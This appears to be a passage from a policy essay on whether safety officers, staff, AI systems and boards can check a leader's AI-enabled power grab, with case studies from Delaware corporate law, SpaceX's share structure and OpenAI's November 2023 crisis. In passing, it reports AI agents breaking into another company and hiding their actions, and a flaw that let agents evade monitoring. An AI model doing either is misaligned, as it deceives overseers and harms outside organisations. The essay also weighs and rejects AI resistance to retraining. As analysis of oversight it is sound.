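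Another remedy is to make keyholders harder to dismiss. Under European data protection law, a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing the role, and legislators could write a similar rule for AI safety officers. The rule would deter a chief executive from openly firing someone for refusing to use their key, but most employers who wanted to fire someone for that reason would give a different one.

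A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish the real reason for a firing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Sayidali et al. observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

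Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a software company, in July. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied firing them over safety concerns but gave no further details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property.

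In their joint letter, the researchers say they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, they lost their jobs even though directors knew about their work. OpenAI may be right about the breach, and outsiders have no good way to check. Either way, the researchers fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

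Whistleblower law is meant to reduce the fear of retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

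An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a suspicious job might therefore have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. The early steps of a power grab can be lawful. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. A leader's quiet use of AI to gain political influence might not meet that definition until very late.

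Congress is considering broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it remained pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

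Other federal legislation could displace the Californian rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to a sponsor's office, a House proposal would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Depending on the final text, the employee protections in SB 53 might survive, move into federal law or disappear.

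Even a generous law would not let a keyholder who speaks up keep her key. It would mainly help outsiders learn of her refusal sooner. Money can matter as much as legal rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's policy now rules out such agreements where they would discourage people from raising safety concerns.

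### When most of the staff refuse

A chief executive can replace one officer quickly but would struggle to replace most of a workforce. Qualified candidates run out, newcomers need time to learn the systems, and a mass departure is hard to hide. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful the threat of a mass departure can be in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, although they were trying to bring back a dismissed chief executive rather than restrain one.

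Mass refusal requires employees to know what they would be refusing. If leadership divides a project into ordinary-looking tasks, most of them may never see anything objectionable. They also need to expect that others will join them, since the first few to refuse can easily lose their jobs without stopping the project. Anthropic's practice of sharing full risk reports with its regular staff might help with both problems, provided the reports mention the project.

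Automation makes it harder for even a well-informed workforce to stop a project by refusing to work on it. Suppose a project would take 1,000 skilled people without AI, the company employs exactly that many, and AI can do a share *a* of the work. The project then needs 1,000 × (1 − *a*) people. Refusal stops it only if the share of staff who refuse is greater than *a*.

| Share of work done by AI | People still needed | Refusals needed to stop the project |
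|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 501 |
| 80% | 200 | 801 |
| 95% | 50 | 951 |

If four in five people refuse, 200 remain willing. They are too few while AI does less than 80 per cent of the work. Once AI reaches that level, they are enough, and the others' refusal no longer stops the work even though the staff have as much integrity as before.

The model is crude. Real work has bottlenecks, so a few irreplaceable specialists may be able to hold out much longer than the model predicts. But a plot might need only a small part of the company's workforce, which would make refusal fail sooner. AI's share of the code also overstates how far a company can do without people, because engineers who review and approve the code can still object to it. Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, as Stix and colleagues note, and the share at leading companies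 has grown since.

Davidson and colleagues expect the process to go much further, and think AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. A leader could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup. Staff may not notice when they lose this leverage, because companies will automate their work for ordinary commercial reasons, long before anyone gives them an order they might want to refuse.

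### AI systems that refuse

If AI systems take over employees' work, perhaps they can also refuse to help with a power grab, as employees could. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers include rules against assisting coups in the documents that describe how their models should behave. They also recommend that AI systems that help build other AI systems refuse to bypass security measures or insert hidden loyalties. Several independent groups would then try to make the models break these rules. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders.

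Making a well-trained AI system a keyholder would restore some of the resistance that automation removes. The system has no salary to lose, and every copy of it would give much the same answer. A chief executive who could find one compliant person in every five might try a million copies without finding one that complies.

An AI system that obeys the law could still help with a power grab. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI system to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system then carries out unethical but lawful orders that help to prepare a coup. The law can also be unclear at the worst moment, as in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about what is legal.

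More fundamentally, whoever can retrain or replace an AI system has removal power over it. Removing an AI system may be easier than replacing people, since one round of retraining can change every copy, so even a million copies that refuse amount to a single keyholder. Leadership may not even need to retrain anything. Developers already keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, with few safety restrictions, for employees to use, and leadership could replace a refusing system with one of these compliant versions.

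Developers could make AI keyholders harder to replace by having AI systems refuse to help weaken other models' safeguards. A leader would then need skilled people to do the retraining, and some of them might refuse or tell others. This obstacle would be worthwhile, but a small team, or a single unrestricted model that can do the team's work, might be enough to get past it.

An AI system that resisted all retraining would have the secure tenure that human keyholders lack, but no one could correct it if its original training had gone wrong. That security does not seem worth the risk, given that OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations in 2026 and tried to hide what they had done.

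It seems better to keep models correctable and make the corrections visible. Anthropic's planned logs would help, since the company intends to search them for training that departs from its published constitution for Claude. But such records can be incomplete. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Even a perfect log would only record the retraining. To prevent it, someone outside leadership's control would have to approve changes to the model before the company's chips would run the new version.

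## Boards and controlling shareholders

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no safety officer can do, so giving a key to the board looks much safer than giving one to an employee. How much safer it is depends on who elects the directors. A chief executive who owns few shares can lose a fight with the board, but a controlling shareholder can replace the directors. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive.

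### A chief executive without a majority of the votes

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever they operate. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of a company's "business and affairs", and the chief executive works under its authority. A board could make itself a keyholder by resolving that no training run above a certain size may start without its approval.

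Suppose a board of nine does this and then refuses a run that the chief executive badly wants. Five directors could dismiss the chief executive the same day, but a chief executive with 1 per cent of the shares could not dismiss them. Friendly directors could not remove the unfriendly ones either, because only shareholders can remove a director, as Mondaq explains. The chief executive would have to persuade shareholders to vote out at least five of the nine, which usually means a public campaign lasting months.

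The argument against removable keyholders assumes that leadership can remove anyone who refuses. A hired chief executive cannot remove the board, so the argument fails in this case and the board can have a real veto. That power may still be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director stays on the board until the shareholders act, and so may still attend meetings and read the board's papers.

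### How a majority shareholder replaces a board

But a shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes can normally remove every director without giving a reason. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) quotes Section 141(k) of the Delaware statute, which allows any director to be removed "with or without cause, by the holders of a majority of the shares".

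Morris James (2016), a Delaware law firm, describes two exceptions to shareholders' power to remove directors without cause. One covers companies with a *classified* or staggered board, where directors serve overlapping terms and only some stand for election each year. Shareholders can remove these directors early only for cause, which roughly means serious misconduct. The other covers companies with *cumulative voting*, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate so that a minority can win a seat. The law limits removal without cause there too, because otherwise the majority could remove the director the minority elected.

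The Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, has stopped companies that tried to give directors more security than this. Jones Day (2016) reports that in December 2015 the court struck down a rule at the oil company VAALCO that allowed directors to be removed only for cause, even though the board was not staggered. Just over a year later, according to Richards, Layton & Finger, it rejected a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required more than a majority vote to remove directors. These rulings protect shareholders against directors who want to entrench themselves, which is usually good. But they also mean that a company with an ordinary board can't protect its directors from a majority shareholder by promising them tenure in its bylaws.

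The shareholder may not have to call a meeting. Under section 228, shareholders can act by *written consent*, which means the holders of enough votes sign a document and deliver it to the company. They don't have to warn anybody first. Many listed companies forbid this in their charters, so their shareholders have to wait for a meeting, but a founder who expects to keep control has little reason to include that ban.

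Section 223 normally lets the remaining directors fill the empty seats, so if a shareholder removes only three of nine directors, the other six could choose the replacements. The shareholder can avoid this by removing all nine or by changing the bylaws to let shareholders fill vacancies. Shareholders have a legal right to change the bylaws, which also set rules such as how many directors must vote for a decision.

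If the charter allows written consent and the board is not staggered, a key held by the board delays a controlling shareholder only for about as long as it takes to find willing replacement directors. Once they are found, the rest can take less than a day. For example, a shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes signs a consent in the morning that removes nine directors and elects nine others. The new board meets that afternoon, approves the training run that the old one refused, and dismisses any officer who objects.

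A staggered board considerably slows a controlling shareholder who wants to replace the directors. If three of nine directors stand for election each year, the shareholder can replace three at the first annual meeting and needs a second to get a majority. A Delaware company can leave up to 13 months between the two. That might be long enough for a regulator or a court to step in, if somebody tells them why the shareholder is replacing directors.

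Changing the company's charter is harder than changing its bylaws. Section 242 requires the board to propose the change before shareholders vote on it, though a shareholder who has just replaced the board can easily meet that requirement. The main obstacle is the *class vote*, which requires the holders of a class of shares to separately approve any change that would damage that class's particular rights. A holder of the whole class can therefore block a shareholder with 90 per cent of the other votes. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let its trust elect directors.

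### CBS and the right to move first

In May 2018, directors of the American broadcaster CBS tried to take control away from Shari Redstone, their controlling shareholder, before she could dismiss them. Chancellor Andre Bouchard's account in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018) takes most of its facts from the directors' complaint. Redstone effectively controlled about 79.6 per cent of the votes through National Amusements, which owned only about 10.3 per cent of CBS by value. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company she controlled. On 13 May, a committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for everyone except National Amusements.

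The committee feared that Redstone would now replace the directors and force the merger through. To prevent this, it proposed that CBS give new voting shares to all its shareholders, including the many who had no vote. Nobody's stake in the company's value would change, but National Amusements' share of the votes would fall from about 80 per cent to 17 per cent. CBS would not issue the shares until a court had approved the plan. The board was due to vote on the plan on 17 May, and on 14 May the directors asked the court to keep Redstone from interfering before then.

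About an hour before the hearing on 16 May, Redstone's lawyers told the court that National Amusements had changed CBS's bylaws by written consent. Without dismissing any directors, she had replaced the majority vote needed for a dividend, including one paid in shares, with a requirement that 90 per cent of directors approve it at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. CBS had 14 directors, so 13 would have to agree, and three of the 14 were National Amusements's own nominees.

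Bouchard froze everything overnight, then lifted the freeze the next day and refused the directors' request. He thought they had a plausible claim that Redstone had breached her duties as controlling shareholder, and that the new bylaw made it hard to call their fears speculative. But he did not think the harm would be irreparable, because the court could later cancel the bylaw, deal with any improper removal of directors, or give a remedy for an unfair merger. Earlier cases also recognised a controlling shareholder's right to act first when a board threatens that control, and nobody could show him a case in which a court had suspended that right in advance. *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, October 2018) described the dispute as recently settled.

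A court might restrain a controlling shareholder if directors could show that the shareholder was about to seize political power, because Bouchard's first reason for not doing so depended on the harm being reversible. The court also moved fast. It heard the case two days after the directors sued and ruled the next day, whereas the judge in the Watergate case took 25 days to rule that the special prosecutor's dismissal was unlawful.

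The directors would still need evidence. The CBS committee knew what Redstone wanted because it had spent months negotiating with her. A leader planning a power grab would have good reason to hide it from the board, and the directors might have no evidence to take to court until it was too late.

### Hollinger and the committee that refused to disband

Bouchard cited the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004) to illustrate what the court could do after the event. Conrad Black had built a newspaper company that owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. He controlled 72.8 per cent of its votes through a chain of holding companies, although his personal economic stake was only around 15 per cent. He had hand-picked most of the outside directors, who included the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger.

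In November 2003, during an investigation into payments that he and other executives had received, Black agreed with the board to resign as chief executive, repay some of the money and lead a search for the best way to sell the company or its assets for the benefit of all the shareholders. He then secretly negotiated to sell his own holding company to the Barclay brothers, who wanted the *Telegraph*. That sale would have given them voting control before the search had properly begun.

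When the directors learned of it in January 2004, they removed Black as chairman and set up a committee to respond. The committee began to consider a *rights plan*, or poison pill, which would make the purchase uneconomic by diluting the buyers' stake. Black had his holding company file a written consent that dissolved the committee and required a unanimous board vote for every significant decision. He, his wife and a close colleague held three of the eleven seats, so he now had a veto over the other eight directors.

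The committee kept meeting anyway. It adopted the rights plan, subject to court approval, and the company sued. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine ruled on 26 February, after a three-day hearing. He found that the statute did not stop Black from changing the bylaws in this way, even to abolish the committee. But Delaware courts also apply rules of fairness, known as equity, and Strine held that Black was using a lawful power to complete a series of broken promises and breaches of duty. He struck down the new bylaws, blocked the sale to the Barclays and allowed the rights plan. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2005, as Delaware Litigation (2005) reports.

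Inside checks worked much better here than one would expect from the replacement argument. Directors whom Black had chosen, some of them his friends, removed him from his two most important posts and kept working after he had abolished their committee. Their refusal also affected the outcome, because without it nobody would have brought the case in the same way or as quickly.

But they needed the court to enforce their refusal. Strine accepted that the statute let Black dissolve the committee, so under the company's own rules the directors had lost. He also pointed out that Black could have removed the entire board by written consent the previous November. Black negotiated instead, because the board might have acted before he could remove it and because trying to remove it carried serious personal risks. The directors might have reported him to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which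 regulates listed companies, and sued his holding company. His fear of outsiders seems to have kept the directors on the board long enough to oppose him.

The facts were also unusually bad for Black. He had signed a contract and broken it, and the court had nearly a thousand exhibits as evidence of what he had done. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* warns that the court allowed the rights plan based on the unique facts of the case. A controlling shareholder who had made no promises to the board would be harder to stop on these grounds.

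Redstone and Black both left the directors in place and changed the voting rules to block board action. A leader who wanted a board to approve a use of compute could instead lower the number of votes required. Because the directors were still in office, both boards could also go to court. If Redstone or Black had replaced the directors first, the new ones would hardly have authorised a lawsuit. The old ones could have challenged their removal, but they would have had to prove an improper purpose, because a majority shareholder needs no cause to remove a director.

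### What directors know and who chose them

Boards get most of their information from executives, so they may not know when to use their powers. Directors of large companies typically meet only a few times a year. Delaware law lets them inspect the company's records, but they need some idea of what to look for. Hollinger's directors did not discover the suspicious payments by themselves. Tweedy Browne, an investment firm that owned a large block of shares, wrote to the board in May 2003 demanding an investigation into more than $70 million in payments. When the directors later asked Black about his dealings with the Barclays, he concealed the dealings.

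Directors of an AI company would probably find this harder still. A newspaper sale leaves contracts and bank transfers that a good lawyer can follow, whereas the chief executive of an AI company manages the people who can explain what a block of compute is for. The board could hire its own technical advisers or use an internal audit team of the kind Schuett recommends. Either would help against a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, but a controlling shareholder could replace the directors who commissioned the work.

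Stock exchanges try to make boards less deferential by requiring *independent* directors, who have no job at the company or other close ties to it. Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that this is not enough when one shareholder controls the votes. That shareholder decides whether independent directors get and keep their seats, which gives them a reason to go along with what it wants. Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest that other shareholders should elect some directors, or at least have a strong say in their election, and that these directors should review decisions in which the controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest.

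The CBS and Hollinger directors show that independent directors can still resist a controlling shareholder. But they were protecting the other shareholders' money, as company law requires, and shareholders might have sued them for doing nothing. A power grab would mostly harm the public, and the company's shareholders might even profit from it. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but if the early steps of a power grab are lawful, a director who objects to them has much weaker legal support.

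### Who controls Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Three of the companies that develop frontier AI have founders with extra votes. Companies do this by issuing two classes of shares. Founders and other insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes per share, while ordinary shares carry one, according to Fortune (2026). If everyone else has one-vote shares, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 9 per cent of the company to hold half the votes, because a fraction *x* of the shares carries half the votes when 10*x* = 1 − *x*.

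Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Those figures are consistent with his shares carrying ten votes each and all others carrying one, which would give him 130 votes for every 87 held by everyone else. He is also chairman and chief executive, so his directors can only advise him or resign in public.

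Alphabet, which owns Google, is less clear-cut. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have in recent years held slightly more than half of the votes between them, but neither has a majority alone. Together they can replace the board, but if they disagree, each needs support from other shareholders, so each is a partial check on the other. Neither is the chief executive, whom the board can dismiss. A chief executive who attempted a power grab would therefore have to get past a board that he or she does not control, but if both founders backed the attempt, they could replace any directors who opposed it.

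SpaceX gives its founder, Elon Musk, the most protection of the three. It bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed just before the sale, puts Musk's share of the votes at about 82 per cent. Some of these votes come from a billion shares that he can already vote but will fully own only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars.

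Most of Musk's votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up to five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. SpaceX counts five of the eight directors as independent under the stock exchange's rules, but two of them hold Class B seats, and Musk can decide the election of all five.

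Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns about 91.6 per cent of them. He would stay even if the other seven directors all voted to dismiss him. Controlling shareholders usually lack this protection. Bebchuk told Reuters, in a story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, that boards normally decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. In the hours or days before it was replaced, an ordinary board could at least suspend the chief executive and warn the staff. SpaceX's charter appears to remove even that chance. Class B holders can also act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice.

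Musk once asked for much less control at Tesla, his car company. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25 per cent of the votes before making it a leader in AI, enough to give him influence "but not so much that I can't be overturned". SpaceX's arrangement also has no expiry date. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants companies to end unequal voting within seven years of going public unless each class of shareholders votes to keep it. It complained that SpaceX's Class B shares keep their extra rights until the owner transfers them.

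SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware rules do not apply to it. Its shareholders must take most disputes with the company or its leaders to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024, and in some cases to arbitration. They cannot bring class actions without the company's agreement. To sue on the company's behalf, they must together hold at least 3 per cent of its shares, which would have cost roughly $53 billion at the June offer price. They would also have to prove something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. A power grab might well meet that standard, but shareholders would need evidence to prove it.

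Lipton, a critic of the arrangement interviewed in TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), expects no lawsuit in most cases. She contrasts this with Delaware, where founders could have extra votes but had to accept closer court supervision in return. SpaceX warns investors that a court might refuse to enforce some of these restrictions, and the 3 per cent rule does not apply when the company itself sues, as Hollinger did. SpaceX's directors could in theory do the same, but they would have to authorise the lawsuit before Musk replaced them and then persuade a two-year-old court to rule as Strine did.

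## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, no shareholder could vote out OpenAI's board, so its directors had more legal security than those at Meta or SpaceX. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. This was probably the most direct test so far of a board's power over the chief executive of a frontier AI company.

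Many of the details come from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in federal court in Oakland in April and May 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, but more than two years after the events, and several had something at stake. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist says he still has a financial interest in the company and thinks it is probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded her own AI company, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI.

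### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both until OpenAI restructured in October 2025. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners. Its directors serve its mission, and Schizer said they may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it.

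The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman, all worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three needed a fourth vote for a majority, and it came from Sutskever, an employee of the company Altman ran.

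That majority was also new. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The majority could easily have disappeared. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, at one point supporting the idea. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have split three to three.

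### The complaints about Altman

At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever assembled a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, Altman would "just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year collecting evidence.

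Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had already complained to Altman in writing in September 2022, saying among other things that constant panic was producing "chaos and churn". In testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she described him telling one person one thing and another the opposite. She also testified that he had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

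McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Toner said no single incident was decisive. She testified that the problem was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

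This part of the story supports the case for inside checks, because two senior employees took their concerns about their chief executive to directors who had the power to act, and the directors acted. But the evidence was weaker than its length suggested. Sutskever had relied on Murati for much of it and had not spoken to most of the people it described, including the colleague who had told Murati a damaging claim about Altman's previous job. Asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. In his memo he suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.

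### From the dismissal to the staff letter

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They also said Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. He quit that day, and three more people left, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

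The directors had not warned Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that someone on the board should have called him first (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Microsoft's first public statement nevertheless supported the new arrangement. In a report published that afternoon, O'Brien (2023) quotes the company as "committed to Mira and their team".

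After the dismissal, the directors met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would contradict its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

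The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Murati was interim chief executive for two days. She moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023), and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve, and that she never told her staff how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati, however, testified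 that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Around 2.30 a.m. she told him that things looked "directionally very bad" because the directors still believed he had to go. She did not expect a letter from the employees to change their minds. Yet early that morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the letter.

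Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter in which they threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati's name came first. They objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its decision to replace Murati. Sutskever told the court he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Piedmont Exedra, he called his change of side "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long throw. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

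### What Microsoft and the staff had at stake

Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, built supercomputers for it and obtained a licence to turn its technology into products. Employees could therefore leave OpenAI and carry on with much the same work at Microsoft, which already had the machines and now offered them jobs. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for the new subsidiary by 18 November, one day after the dismissal.

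Toner testified that this offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board get control of its employees, and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting another company or joining a competitor. Both accounts may be accurate. Microsoft could have made the offer to protect its investment and still have deprived the board of its best argument for holding out, which was that the employees had nowhere comparable to go.

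The employees had money at stake too, but it is unclear how much. Sutskever's shares were worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified that on the weekend of the dismissal he had not worried about losing them, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what they had been worth then. Neither his stake nor Kokotajlo's much smaller one is a good guide to what a typical signatory stood to lose.

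Anyone with shares had a reason to want OpenAI to survive, whatever they thought of Altman. The independent directors held no shares, which was meant to keep their judgement free of financial interest but may also have made them slow to see how the staff would react.

### The terms of Altman's return

Shear, the board's own choice, also weakened its position. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 21 November, four days after announcing the dismissal, the board agreed to rehire Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour.

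D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he did not think safety was the challenge. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

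One of the directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first. When OpenAI confirmed the new arrangement, it promised an independent review of what had happened and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

Legal tenure protected the directors less than it appeared to. Nobody could dismiss them, but enough pressure produced the same result through resignations. This took Altman's supporters four days and the help of nearly everyone at OpenAI, whereas Redstone needed only a written consent to change the rules at CBS. Even so, most courts or regulators would need much longer than four days to intervene.

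### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate. It examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. At the same time, Altman returned to the board, three new directors joined it, and OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

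The summary of WilmerHale's findings partly supported both sides. The firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately described its reasons in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning the important people affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

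The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and rules out concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development. Later testimony blurs that distinction somewhat. Murati complained that Altman had misled colleagues about whether a model needed a safety review, which could count as a matter of trust or of safety. She called her own concerns "completely management related", which is closer to WilmerHale's view. Sutskever, however, said Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

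Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. They had not taken part in the dismissal, but they had joined the board under the agreement that reversed it. A finding that Altman had to be removed would have restarted the crisis they had come to end. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale confirmed the specific allegations and thought them too minor to require his removal, or could not confirm them.

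### What the jury decided in 2026

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to award $150 billion to the nonprofit and to remove both men from their posts.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury found after about two hours of deliberation that Elon Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous finding and dismissed the claims that day. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she said substantial evidence supported the finding.

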